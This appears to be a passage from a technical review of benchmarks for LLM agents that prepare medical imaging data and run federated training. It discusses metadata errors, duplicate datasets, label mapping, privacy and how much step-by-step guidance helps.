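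Some failures were unrelated to matching. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly debated whether to select a dataset but did not open the file that described it. Gemma 3 27B, asked to pick a skin cancer dataset, produced philosophical monologues in foreign languages and tutorials on freelancing. Both models failed all five attempts as C1 in histopathology. The low pass rate therefore reflects both poor judgement and failure to do the task, and newer models should have much less trouble doing it.

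### Checking the data as well as the description

*FedReady*, published in November 2026, uses newer agents and adds a check that FedAgentBench lacks. The server first lists candidate sites using short profiles that omit private details. A candidate can join only if its agent's code for converting the local data works on up to eight real records and the converted data passes further checks across the full dataset.

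The written profiles alone were not enough to rule out unsuitable datasets. Over the four tasks, the server kept 49 combinations of site and task, of which 32 were eligible (recall 1.00, precision 0.65). The local checks then removed all 17 unsuitable combinations without losing an eligible one. Glaucoma diagnosis had the lowest first-stage precision, at 0.53. One site had numeric diagnosis columns but no codebook, so nobody could tell which number meant glaucoma.

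The server's low precision was deliberate. A site that the server rejects cannot return, while a later check can still remove an unsuitable one, so the early stage should keep any plausible site. Precision matters more in FedAgentBench, which has no later phase meant to reject an entire dataset. In another *FedReady* experiment, on glaucoma alone, the system skipped the profiles and went straight to local checks. It still admitted exactly the ten eligible sites, but used 10% more tokens than with the profiles. Each setting was run only once.

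The remaining errors mostly exclude good data. Two other agent configurations each missed five of the 32 eligible combinations, but neither admitted an unsuitable one. Keyword matching can also cause errors in ordinary code. During development, a parser treated the letters "seg" as evidence of segmentation labels and ignored folders named after diagnoses, so it dropped a suitable dataset of 4,217 records without warning. The results are encouraging, but the sites were public datasets on one computer, and the developers compiled the list of correct answers without an independent check.

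### When the metadata is missing or wrong

In both benchmarks, the agent selects a dataset by comparing one text with another. The planted errors that Saha and colleagues describe affect the files, not the data cards. A hospital archive may have no data cards. In radiology, the nearest equivalent is the DICOM header, a set of fields stored with each image that records details such as the scanner type and body part. An agent could build a data card from these fields, but the card would have the same gaps and errors.

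In *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, Iancu, Bauer and colleagues (2025) examined about 151,000 imaging studies from two departments of a German university hospital. The modality field was consistently present. The body part was missing from 32% of series, the groups of images that make up a study. Some series, such as structured reports, would not be expected to list a body part, but 24% of series containing scans also lacked one. The field for left or right was empty in 95% of all series and in 46% of knee series, where the side matters. An agent that accepted only series marked "chest" could lose a large share of the chest scans.

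These figures come from one hospital, and other collections differ. *Building RadiologyNET*, which describes a large radiology database, reports that the body-part field was empty in 59.4% of cases. With a radiologist's advice, the database's developers wrote text-matching rules to infer the missing values from other fields. An agent could write similar rules, but someone would still have to check them against the images.

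A wrong entry is harder to handle than an empty one because nothing marks it as suspect. Iancu and colleagues explain that staff choose a preset scanning protocol, and for some patients a protocol meant for another part of the body gives a better picture. The scanner then records the protocol's body part rather than the one scanned. Their paper cites earlier work that found chest images labelled "ABDOMEN" or "HEAD". The permitted terms also change between versions of the standard. "LEG" became "LOWERLEG", so a search for one term would miss images filed under the other.

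The recorded view direction can be just as unreliable. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* found that the series description stated the projection, such as frontal or lateral, for only 56.5% of 22,274 images. In 364 of those (2.9%), it would have labelled a side view as frontal, which is far more than the handful of wrong images in each FedAgentBench dataset.

Radiologists have little reason to correct these fields. As *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* pointed out after a 2016 meeting, wrong or blank fields rarely interfere with viewing an image but can cause complex problems when people combine datasets. The header usually describes a scan's technical details rather than the diagnosis, so an agent would have to find the labels elsewhere, for example in written reports.

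Software can correct some of these labeling problems. *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* tested a program that assigns standard labels to scans. On head CT, it got the modality right in all 42 cases and the body part in 36 of 41. Headers can also reveal errors in a dataset's description. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* describes using header data to identify the anatomy and removing a few images of the pelvis and abdomen. Across these studies, modality is the most dependable field and anatomy is much less so, which makes reading the modality from a header the easy part of an agent's task.

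A data card can be correct in every field and still lead an agent to train a model that learns the wrong thing. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) examined public mammography datasets, including one whose two classes were normal breasts and suspicious findings. No image size occurred in both classes, so a program could tell them apart by size alone. After all the images were resized to 224 by 224 pixels, a control based on texture still reached an AUROC of 0.847.

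### Datasets that contain the same patients

Two datasets can each be suitable on their own but unsuitable together if they contain the same scans. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for shared scans in 1,034 public datasets containing 564,885 3D scans in total. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 points and recorded whether each point was brighter than the scan's median brightness. This gave each scan a code of 4,096 ones and zeros, and they counted two scans as duplicates if their codes differed in at most 100 places. They found more copies by adjusting the method and by tracing datasets by hand.

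Kirchhoff and colleagues found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. The true number is probably higher, because when they inspected 4,000 pairs that the method had not flagged, they found 974 duplicates, many of them different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. To compare datasets, they counted 782 small collections from the OpenNeuro repository as one dataset, which left 253. Of these, 136 shared scans with at least one other dataset. Removing the known copies would shrink the whole collection by only 7.2%, so the lost volume matters less than where the copies end up.

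Dataset names often don't show that two datasets overlap. The liver dataset LiTS, for example, is also part of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, under the name MSD03, and larger collections include it too. An agent that trained a model on one collection and tested it on another could be testing on the training data. In a federated project, two clients could hold data from the same patients, which would then count twice in training the shared model. FedAgentBench computes its F1 score by checking each chosen dataset against the eligible list separately, so noticing an overlap doesn't raise an agent's score.

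Training and test data can also overlap within one dataset. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced part of a brain-tumour MRI benchmark to a source with 3,064 images from only 233 patients. The study could trace only an eighth of the test images, because the other sources had no patient identifiers. Of those it could trace, 95.5% had another image of the same patient in the training set. In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that the training and test sets of WSI-Bench share 83.1% of their cases. WSI-VQA had no shared cases, but all the hospitals in its test set also appeared in its training set.

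An agent may inherit a faulty data split by following instructions. Feng and colleagues tell their data-preparation agent that it need not make a new split if the dataset already has one. This is usually sensible because it keeps results comparable with earlier work, but if the existing split puts the same patients in both the training and test sets, the new model's test score will include those patients.

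Kirchhoff and colleagues propose a short, machine-readable record for each collection that lists its source datasets, known overlaps, processing steps and licences. This would give an agent two kinds of information that the M3Bench example cards lack. They also offer a website where researchers can compare their scans with about 526,000 stored codes without uploading the images. An agent with such a tool could check for copies before training, although the method can miss rotated, flipped or cropped copies.

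## Can agents reconcile data across hospitals and start federated training?

Once FedAgentBench's agents have picked the hospitals, they have to clean each hospital's files, map its class names to a shared set, choose a training algorithm and start the training. In the pathology tests, nearly all the language models could start the training, but the earlier steps were much harder. On the skin cancer task, ten of the 24 models cleaned the files almost perfectly and ten others failed almost completely. Only DeepSeek-V3 mapped every class name correctly. All the hospitals were simulated, and reviews of real federations suggest that the main obstacles there are organisational.

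Unless noted otherwise, the FedAgentBench figures below come from tests with step-by-step instructions.

### Cleaning the files

Saha and colleagues score cleaning with three rates. Schema compliance is the share of folders and files placed in the right structure, with one subfolder per class. Duplicate removal is the share of duplicates the agent deletes. Format normalisation is the share of files it converts correctly to a common format and resolution. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 image files, including four duplicates. An agent that puts 980 files in the right place, deletes three duplicates and leaves 50 files in the wrong format would score 0.98, 0.75 and 0.95 respectively.

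Few models scored anywhere near the middle in dermatology:

| Cleaning rates | Models |
|---|---|
| All three at least 0.90 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen QwQ 32B, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3 8B |
| In between | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.42–0.44), GPT-4 Turbo (0.33–0.41), Gemma 2 9B (0.15–0.24), Llama 3 70B (0.11–0.17) |
| All three at most 0.04 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and its 70B version, Qwen3 235B, 30B and 14B, Gemma 3 27B and 12B |

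Each model's three rates lie within 0.09 of one another, although the jobs are quite different. This suggests that a run completed either nearly all of the work or nearly none of it, depending on whether the agent got its cleaning to work. Claude's rates are about what two good runs out of five would give, and it also passed two of five cleaning attempts in histopathology. The ten models near zero in dermatology are the same ten that failed all five attempts in histopathology.

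Larger models did not reliably perform better. Llama 3 8B scored 1.00 on schema compliance, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B and 0.01 for Qwen3 235B. Models that did well on one task also did not reliably do well on the next. In histopathology, only o3-mini passed every data-card test, but it cleaned no data. Saha and colleagues report that agents often skipped cleaning steps when given several tasks at once, and that some reasoning models guessed at the folder structure instead of inspecting it.

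The three rates don't account for any good data an agent damages while fixing errors. An agent that deletes all four duplicates along with 60 images that aren't duplicates still gets a duplicate removal rate of 1.00. This could easily happen with HAM10000, because about a quarter of its lesions appear in more than one photograph, and a loose search for similar images would treat some of those photographs as copies.

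### Mapping the labels

The harmonisation agent lists every class at its site and writes the mapping, for example from "nevus" (a mole) to "benign". Local software then moves the images into new folders.

Exact match is the share of label mappings that agree with the researchers' reference mapping. Coverage is the share of a site's classes that the agent maps successfully, and the conflict rate is the share with ambiguous mappings. The dermatology results range from perfect to zero:

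| Model | Exact match | Coverage | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o cleaned the files almost perfectly but matched fewer than a fifth of the labels. Cleaning mostly involves moving and converting files, while matching labels requires some knowledge of what they mean. GPT-4.1's modest score may be partly due to the particular label names in the skin datasets, since it passed all five harmonisation attempts in histopathology.

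The conflict rate adds almost no information beyond coverage, because the two add up to exactly 1 for 23 of the 24 models. The scoring therefore seems to count any class without a usable mapping as a conflict, even if the agent skipped it.

Exact match is never more than 0.09 below coverage. If both rates count the same classes, most failures are classes that the agent left unresolved. GPT-4.1 resolved 65% of the classes and got about 94% of those right. GPT-4o resolved 27% and got about two thirds of those right. An unresolved class is safer than a wrong mapping, which gives no warning, because software can list unresolved classes for a person to decide.

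### How one wrong mapping spoils both training and testing

Saha and colleagues describe an agent that mapped both "nevus" and "melanoma metastasis" to "benign" to simplify its mapping. A nevus is benign, but a melanoma metastasis is cancer that has spread to another part of the body.

Suppose a hospital has 700 images of moles, 200 of melanomas and 100 of metastases (these counts are invented). Correct labels would give 300 malignant images, but the faulty mapping gives 200 because it labels the metastases benign. If the agent uses 80% of each group for training and 20% for testing, the training set contains 80 mislabeled metastases and the test set contains 20.

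On the 200 test images, two models each flag 36 of the 40 melanomas and wrongly flag 7 of the 140 moles. Model A has learned the faulty rule and flags none of the 20 metastases. Model B flags 18 of them, perhaps because other hospitals labelled their metastases correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the faulty labels | 94.5% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with correct labels | 84.5% | 93.5% |
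| Recall with the faulty labels | 90% | 90% |
| Recall with correct labels | 60% | 90% |

Model A scores nine points higher than Model B on the faulty test, although it misses 24 of the 60 cancers and Model B misses only six. A validation set from the same hospital would have the same fault, so an agent trying to improve its model would move towards Model A, and more training or a better network would not help.

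In a federation, updates from hospitals with correct labels would counteract those from a hospital with wrong labels. Federated averaging gives more weight to sites with more images, so the outcome would depend partly on how many images the hospital with wrong labels has. The server doesn't receive the images, so the cause would be hard to find from there.

The exact-match score also understates this kind of error. If the hospital had eight classes and the agent mapped the other seven correctly, the agent would score 7/8, or about 0.88. It would get the same score if its only mistake were misfiling a rare, harmless growth. Weighting each class by its number of images and by the harm of a mistake would make the score more useful.

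One remedy is to give the agent an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records how medical terms are related. *Ontology- and LLM-based data harmonization for federated learning in healthcare* (Grosso, Quinney and colleagues, 2026) combines ontologies with a language model to align health records. If the ontology lists metastatic melanoma as a cancer, the agent has to guess less. Image folders would still be harder to align than records if their names were local abbreviations that no ontology contains.

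### Choosing one of 40 algorithms

After harmonisation, a server agent reads descriptions of 40 federated algorithms and picks one. Many of them try to deal with client drift, in which each hospital's training pulls the model towards its own patients. Four examples show how the options differ:

- **FedAvg** is the standard federated averaging described earlier.
- **FedProx** adds a penalty that grows as a hospital's model moves away from the shared one.
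- **SCAFFOLD** keeps a running estimate of each hospital's drift and corrects the training steps for it.
- **FedRep**, a personalised method, shares the layers that extract features from an image but lets each hospital keep its own final layers.

In FedProx, hospital *k* looks for the weights *w* that minimise

$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

where $F_k$ is the error on its own data and $w_t$ is the shared model from the start of the round. A larger μ keeps the hospitals closer together. If μ is zero, the penalty disappears and each hospital trains as in FedAvg.

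Agents often chose a poor algorithm for federated training. In histopathology, the agent that selects the algorithm passed 39 of 120 attempts across the 24 models, slightly fewer than the 42 for label harmonisation. The agent that launches the training passed 105. Saha and colleagues rank federated training among the easier phases, but that ranking applies only to the launch.

It isn't clear that anyone could pick the best algorithm from a description. Cremonesi, Innocenti and colleagues (2024), in *A cautionary tale on the cost-effectiveness of collaborative AI*, ran six federated methods on seven medical datasets, and every method except FedAvg came first on at least one. FedAvg came within 0.03 of the best score on four datasets, but on heart disease records it scored 0.36 against the winner's 0.72. *Revisit the Stability of Vanilla Federated Learning Under Diverse Conditions* reports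 that FedAvg works steadily without much tuning, while newer methods can beat it only with settings that are hard to find. FedAvg is therefore a defensible default for an agent that can't run a trial.

NVIDIA describes a system called Auto-FL in which an agent tests federated methods under a fixed training budget. The agent may edit only certain parts of the program, the system logs every run, and a researcher can interrupt at any time.

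Cremonesi and colleagues also tested an alternative in which each hospital trains its own model and the models combine their predictions for each new patient, for example by voting. Average accuracy across the seven datasets was about the same as with federated training, but this approach took about one fifteenth of the training time and sent about one sixtieth of the data over the network. It did worse on kidney CT scans, where its best Dice score was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for federated training. An agent whose only job is to choose a federated algorithm has no reason to suggest this alternative.

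### What the training-start score measures

A run passes this phase once training starts, no matter how poor the resulting model is. It could pass with metastases in the benign folder, or with settings that make the error grow every round.

Success at starting training doesn't seem to depend on the earlier steps. In histopathology, DeepSeek-R1 failed every attempt at reading data cards, cleaning, harmonising labels and choosing an algorithm, but passed all five attempts at starting training. Three other models did the same. Either the researchers gave the last agent properly prepared inputs, or it started training without checking whether they were.

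The dermatology scores for starting training are harder to interpret because they probably reflect the choice of algorithm as well as the launch. GPT-4o scored only 0.21, although its launching agent passed five out of five in histopathology. That score is much closer to the result for its algorithm-selecting agent, which passed one out of five. Most of the other models follow the same pattern.

### Helmsman and AgentFL-Bench

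AgentFL-Bench starts roughly where FedAgentBench stops. Its 16 tasks come with ready-made datasets, and each request names the dataset and usually the type of network, so the agents mainly have to work out how to train across the clients. *Helmsman*, the October 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, also describes an agent system called Helmsman.

A planning agent first searches the web and a collection of research papers and drafts a plan. Another agent criticises the plan, and a person must approve it before coding begins. If the request leaves out something essential, the system asks for it. A supervisor agent then divides the program into four modules, which cover the data and model, the clients, the server, and the rule for combining updates. Each module has one agent that writes code and one that tests it.

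The program then runs for five rounds in a simulation. An evaluator agent looks first for crashes, then for problems that don't crash the program, such as accuracy that never improves or a round in which no clients take part. A debugging agent has up to ten attempts to repair the program. These checks are stricter than FedAgentBench's, because a model that learns nothing should fail them. The full system completed all seven test tasks, but none without the simulation and its checks. It also completed all seven without the human approval step, so approval seems to matter less when requests are complete and clear.

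To measure final accuracy, the researchers trained for 100 rounds and repeated each experiment three times. They also replaced the agents' method with FedAvg, FedProx or a specialised method designed by people, keeping the rest of the task the same. The agents' method performed best on seven of the first 13 tasks, and a specialised method performed best on the other six.

Only two of the 16 tasks are medical, and both involve skin lesions. The others cover everyday photographs, handwriting, speech and movement data from wearable sensors. The first medical task asks for a diagnostic model trained across five hospitals:

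| Method | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 57.1% ± 1.4 |
| FedProx | 61.1% ± 0.7 |
| FedNova (specialised) | 62.9% ± 0.5 |
| Agents' method | 63.8% ± 0.9 |

The agents clearly beat FedAvg, but their lead over FedNova is no larger than the variation between runs.

In the other medical task, five hospitals can label only 20% of their DermaMNIST images, and the program has to choose which ones. The agents' method reached 72.9% accuracy, only about six points above the roughly 67% it would get by calling every image an ordinary mole. It's unclear which version of the system produced this result. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0 to write the code, but the appendix marks this task as failed for that version. Later versions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed all 16 tasks, at an average cost of $1.04 and $0.57 per task, respectively.

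General coding agents often failed at the same requests. According to *Helmsman*, Codex completed six of the 16 tasks and Claude Code completed seven. Both failed the five-hospital diagnosis task, and only Claude Code completed the labelling task. Newer versions would probably do better.

Neither benchmark covers the whole job. AgentFL-Bench measures final accuracy but doesn't require agents to clean up files or match class names between clients. One of its tasks has noisy images and another has wrong labels, but both call for a training method that tolerates the errors. FedAgentBench tests the cleaning and mapping but stops when training begins. Measuring the full effect of a wrong label mapping, perhaps the most dangerous mistake described here, would require a benchmark that includes the mapping and tests the final model against correct labels.

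### Do the agents see patient data?

Saha and colleagues state that their design prevents agents from accessing raw data, model weights or sensitive metadata, because local tools handle the files. But their cleaning agent must find duplicates, wrong labels and images of the wrong body part or modality, and delete stray files such as dermatologists' notes.

The agent can do some of this work without seeing private data. For example, a local tool can compare files and report only that it deleted four duplicates. But finding an MRI scan among skin photographs requires inspecting the images. The language model would see patient data if it did this itself, and using a separate image classifier would leave the hard part of the agent's job to the classifier.

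Where the language model runs also affects patient privacy. Saha and colleagues used outside services from OpenAI, Groq and Deep Infra. Even when the code runs inside the hospital, the results of each tool call go to the model to determine the next step, so with an outside service they leave the hospital. File names in a folder listing may include a patient's name or record number, and an error message may print the spreadsheet row that caused the error. Publishers of public datasets normally remove such details, so the simulation would rarely reveal this problem.

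None of FedAgentBench's 13 metrics measures disclosure, so the privacy claim describes how the system should work rather than a test result. Researchers could test the claim without much difficulty by planting invented patient names in file names and notes, then searching for them in everything that reaches the language model or the server.

A hospital could avoid outside services by running an open model on its own computers. Qwen QwQ 32B is a plausible candidate because it cleaned the dermatology files almost perfectly, had the second-best exact-match score, and needs far less hardware than DeepSeek-V3. The messages between hospitals would still need screening.

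Newer designs make that screening harder. In *FedEHR-Agents* (2026), agents at different hospitals build models from health records and share what they have learned about modelling, but not the records. The server combines these lessons into instructions and sends them to every agent. Small hospitals could then benefit from the experience of larger ones. But the lessons are free text, which is harder to check than the settings and status signals that FedAgentBench's agents exchange. Advice such as "exclude the two patients with this rare disease" would reveal that two patients have the disease.

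### Simulated and real federations

Most research on federated learning in healthcare does not involve a real network of hospitals. *Federated learning in healthcare* (Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 772 papers and found only 25 real deployments (3.2%). An earlier review by Teo and colleagues (abstract on Paperguide) found real-life applications in 5.2% of 612 papers up to August 2023. The reviews searched different sources and may have used different definitions, so the lower figure doesn't show that deployment has become rarer.

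The real deployments identified by Pitsik and colleagues generally performed almost as well as models trained on pooled data. In simulations by Cremonesi and colleagues, methods that kept the data separate did worse, reaching on average 83% of the pooled model's performance. Published deployments may be a favourable sample, since projects that fail because of contract or firewall problems are unlikely to produce papers.

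Pitsik and colleagues conclude that the gap between research and deployment comes mainly from infrastructure and organisation rather than algorithms. They list complex infrastructure, differences between sites' data, incomplete labels and untested privacy mechanisms as common barriers. Agents could help with the data differences and incomplete labels, but a better choice among 40 algorithms would probably make little difference to whether a project goes ahead.

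Hospitals can also lose their network connection during training. In the earlier example, hospital A's 900 images and hospital B's 100 gave a shared weight of 0.24. If B disconnects, the server has only A's value of 0.20, and if this happens often, the model learns little about B's patients. FedAgentBench assumes a stable network and has no way to monitor or interrupt training as it runs. *Agentic Federated Learning* argues that agents with the right tools could monitor the connections and adapt. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches*, which covers 17 studies of mental health prediction, found that few included realistic network problems or participants who drop out, and few discussed formal rules for governing the data.

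A simulated hospital also runs whatever code the agent sends it. Apart from its legal duties, a real hospital may want its staff to review the code first. The M3Bench agent in the chest CT run launched training three times and edited its code between attempts. If five hospitals each had to approve every version, the run would need 15 approvals instead of five. An agent that works by trial and error may therefore save less time in a federation than on one machine, unless the hospitals agree in advance on what it may change.

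Companies have begun to sell agents for this setting. In January 2026, Lifebit launched a platform that brings agents to health data at its source, and the company argues that the idea has "moved from research paper to deployed system". The launch doesn't show how often the agents map a label correctly or how much work they save hospital staff.

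## How much does step-by-step guidance change the results?

Listing the steps made little difference in FedAgentBench. In the histopathology environment, the 24 models passed a combined 492 of 840 checks with the steps listed (fine-grained guidance) and 486 with only the objective (goal-oriented guidance). Other kinds of help seem to matter far more. M3Builder completed 82% of its runs in its full form, but 21% when its agents could not debug their code.

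### Kinds of help

A benchmark can help its agents in several ways, each of which takes a different part of the job off their hands:

| Kind of help | What the agent receives | What it no longer has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Listed steps | An ordered list of actions | The plan |
| Worked example | A sample of the procedure or of the finished output | The expected form of the work |
| Code template | A working script with gaps to fill | Most of the programming |
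| Expert solution report | A description of a winning method | The strategy |
| Reusable skill | A folder of instructions and scripts for one type of task | How specialists usually do it |
| Human checkpoint | A person's review between stages | Whether the work is good enough to continue |

Most benchmarks combine several of these. M3Bench supplies the first three, while Cao and colleagues give the agents they test only a short task description, labelled data and standard software. Feedback, such as an error message or a test score, is another form of help, but it arrives after the agent has acted.

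### Steps or only a goal

The cleaning agent in FedAgentBench gives a good example of the two styles. The wording here is invented, but the steps match the agent's actual duties. Fine-grained guidance might read:

> List the contents of the image folder. Create one subfolder per class and move each image into the right one. Delete all files that are not images. Find duplicates and keep one copy of each. Remove any image that does not show skin. Convert the remaining images to one format and resolution.

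The goal-oriented version might be a single sentence:

> Prepare this hospital's images for training a skin cancer classifier.

With the short version of the instructions, the agent has to think to check for duplicates and images of the wrong body part, and the pipeline won't crash if it skips these checks.

Saha and colleagues conclude that listed steps help almost every model, especially the weaker ones, and that capable models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 do about as well without them. Their histopathology results support only part of this. By the printed totals, 12 of the 24 models did better with the steps, eight scored the same and four did worse. One of the 12, Llama 4 Maverick, has different totals but identical pass counts with and without the steps, so the true number is probably 11.

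| Model | Steps listed | Objective only | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.29% | 94.29% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.43% | 88.57% | One fewer pass in cleaning |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.71% | 80.00% | Two fewer in cleaning |
| o4-mini | 77.14% | 68.57% | One fewer each in cleaning, labels and launch |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.14% | 65.71% | Three more in cleaning |
| Llama 3 70B | 54.29% | 60.00% | One more each in cleaning and labels |
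| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.43% | 57.14% | Two more in launching training |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.71% | 31.43% | Two more in cleaning |

Each passing run adds 2.86 points, so even the largest gap in the table is a difference of three runs. Chance could easily explain most of the gaps.

The strongest models lose little or nothing without the steps, and the weakest don't benefit from having them. Eight models scored below 50% with listed steps. Without the steps, six of these scored the same, one lost a single pass, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained two. Better instructions probably aren't enough for a model that writes tutorials on freelancing when asked to pick a dataset. The models that gained most from the steps, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were in the middle and upper part of the range.

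The three client-selection agents have identical pass counts under both styles for 23 of the 24 models, and the agent that chooses the training algorithm has identical counts for all 24. For that last agent, 18 models passed between one and four of their five runs. Two separate batches of five runs would give the same count only about a quarter to a third of the time for each of these models, so 18 matches out of 18 would be very unlikely. Either the models behaved almost identically each time, or the same runs were reported under both styles. The comparison therefore depends mainly on the results for cleaning, label harmonisation and launching the training.

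Agents passed 54 of 120 cleaning attempts with step-by-step guidance and the same number without it. The guidance helped slightly in label harmonisation, where agents passed 42 attempts with it and 37 without.

The dermatology scores vary more between the two styles, but the averages are again close. Without the steps, the average F1 score for dataset selection fell from 0.73 to 0.68, the exact-match score for labels from 0.32 to 0.29, and the training-start score from 0.38 to 0.34. The share of files in the right folders rose from 0.47 to 0.49. Individual models changed much more, in both directions. On the folder measure, GPT-4 Turbo rose from 0.41 to 1.00 without the steps, and GPT-4.1-mini fell from 1.00 to 0.57. Some strong models also did worse without the steps. DeepSeek-V3's exact-match score dropped from 1.00 to 0.81, and Qwen QwQ 32B's from 0.87 to 0.57.

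Saha and colleagues base their claim on all six environments, so the steps may help more in the other four. The effect may be small partly because goal-oriented guidance in FedAgentBench still includes a lot of help. The agents keep their data cards, code templates and tools, and the benchmark divides the project into seven roles for them. An agent whose only job is to pick an algorithm from a list has little left to plan. A fairer test of planning would give one agent the whole project with a one-sentence instruction.

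### What happens when M3Builder loses its help

Feng and colleagues removed one part of M3Builder at a time and ran each version twice on the 14 tasks:

| Version | Completed runs (of 28) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 23 | 82.14% |
| No instruction to check its own work | 22 | 78.57% |
| No example workflows | 16 | 57.14% |
| One agent instead of four | 11 | 39.29% |
| No debugging | 6 | 21.43% |

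The example workflows are the closest equivalent to FedAgentBench's listed steps. The Data Engineer's workflow, for instance, starts with inspecting the folders and previewing the label files, and ends with writing a script, running it and fixing any errors. Removing the workflows led to seven fewer successes, spread over all four types of task. That is a much bigger effect than in FedAgentBench, though 28 runs per version is a small sample.

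The workflows may matter more here because, besides giving a plan, they specify which sample files to imitate, where to save the data loader and which training script to copy. Without them, an agent could plan the project sensibly and still save a file where the next agent will not find it. Part of the 25-point drop may therefore reflect missing information about the workspace rather than poor planning.

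Some instructions also seem to be fixes for particular benchmark tasks. Feng and colleagues tell the Data Engineer to open any file called "labels.json" in full instead of previewing it. The preview tool shows only the first five entries, and OASIS, the brain MRI dataset in M3Bench, keeps its full list of labels in a file with that name. An agent that only previewed the file could train a model on an incomplete list. The instruction is sensible, but it probably raises the score on one of the 14 tasks without making the agent better at handling new data.

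Using four agents instead of one more than doubled the success rate, possibly because each agent had shorter instructions. The rival coding assistants had the instructions for all four roles in one long prompt and did no better than the single agent, so a complete list of steps was not enough to improve the results.

Debugging made the largest difference. Without it, an agent had one attempt at its code, while the full system averaged about two rounds of correction. Telling the agent to check its own work added only one success, although agents without that instruction needed more rounds to finish. Error messages seem to help far more than self-criticism, probably because they give the agent facts it didn't have before.

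Cao and colleagues found something similar in November 2026 with much newer models. After an agent had built a segmentation program, they let it revise the program's outlines on 20 test cases for up to five rounds. They did this for 14 combinations of program and task. Agents that could only look at their own outlines raised the mean Dice score from 0.659 to 0.689. Agents that also received the true Dice score after each round reached 0.790, above nnU-Net's 0.765 on the same cases.

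The agents could not tell whether their own changes were improvements. When they worked by eye, they rated 91% of their modified cases as better than before, but only 50% were. On four tasks, rounds two to five raised the mean Dice score by 0.119 when the agents had the true score, but by only 0.004 when they did not. The true score is unavailable for a new patient because it requires an expert's outline of the same image. But a benchmark that lets agents score their work on labelled data during development helps them a great deal.

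### Templates, built-in knowledge and skills

Feng and colleagues did not test M3Builder without its code templates, which may be its most important help. Kenia and colleagues argue that M3Builder's success on M3Bench probably reflects problems that templates can solve. In *Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran M3Builder on six datasets and counted every correction, hint or template that a person supplied as an intervention. M3Builder needed one intervention on BTCV, an abdominal CT dataset that is also in M3Bench, and between three and six on each of the other five. This evidence is indirect and weak because it rests on one familiar dataset, but the pattern is what one would expect if M3Builder depends on material prepared in advance.

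Zhao and colleagues' own system, AutoMedImg, needed no interventions during the run on any of the six, but its agents relied on knowledge bases that people had assembled beforehand, including a hand-curated set of network designs from leading competition entries. The knowledge bases contain warnings about common mistakes, such as resizing a 3D scan without preserving the physical distances between points. GPT-oss, an open model that Zhao and colleagues tested without the knowledge bases, made this mistake and got a Dice score of just 0.007 on one abdominal CT dataset.

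Guidance can be packaged as reusable skills that different agents can use. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a folder with written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates or examples for a class of tasks. It tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks, with and without skills prepared by people. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science, at 28.8 percentage points, and much smaller in software engineering, at 11.6. None of the eight subject areas is medicine, but medical imaging may be closer to natural science, since it relies on specialist conventions that general programming experience doesn't teach.

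In the three combinations tested, agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower than agents with no skills. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to confidently worded but wrong instructions.

Other studies are less favourable to skills. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), handcrafted skills raised GPT 5.4's pass rate only from 47.6% to 49.0%, and lowered the smaller GPT 5.4 Mini's from 44.0% to 39.5%. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance drops when agents have to choose which skills to load, and when irrelevant skills are mixed in with useful ones. A hospital that gives its agent a large library of skills could therefore see much less benefit than was measured in a benchmark that supplies only the relevant ones.

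### Giving agents the winning method

If agents fail at medical imaging because they don't know the best approach, telling them the approach should help. Kenia and colleagues tested this by running three agent scaffolds (AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent) on 11 medical competitions from MLE-bench, with and without a report by each competition's winners. The reports explained the method but did not include the full code.

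| Competition and measure | Agent | Without report | With report | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANZCR, AUROC | AIDE | 0.807 | 0.910 | 0.973 |
| RANZCR, AUROC | ML-Master | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.973 |
| SIIM-COVID, detection precision | AIDE | 0.236 | 0.393 | 0.623 |
| UWGI, overlap and boundary score | AIDE | 0.366 | 0.000 | 0.879 |
| HuBMAP, Dice | ML-Master | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.948 |

Excluding one competition that had no report, there are 30 pairs of results, each comparing an agent's results with and without a report. The agent did better with the report in nine pairs, worse in 16 and the same in five, where it scored zero or failed both times. No agent with a report matched the human reference in any of these ten competitions.

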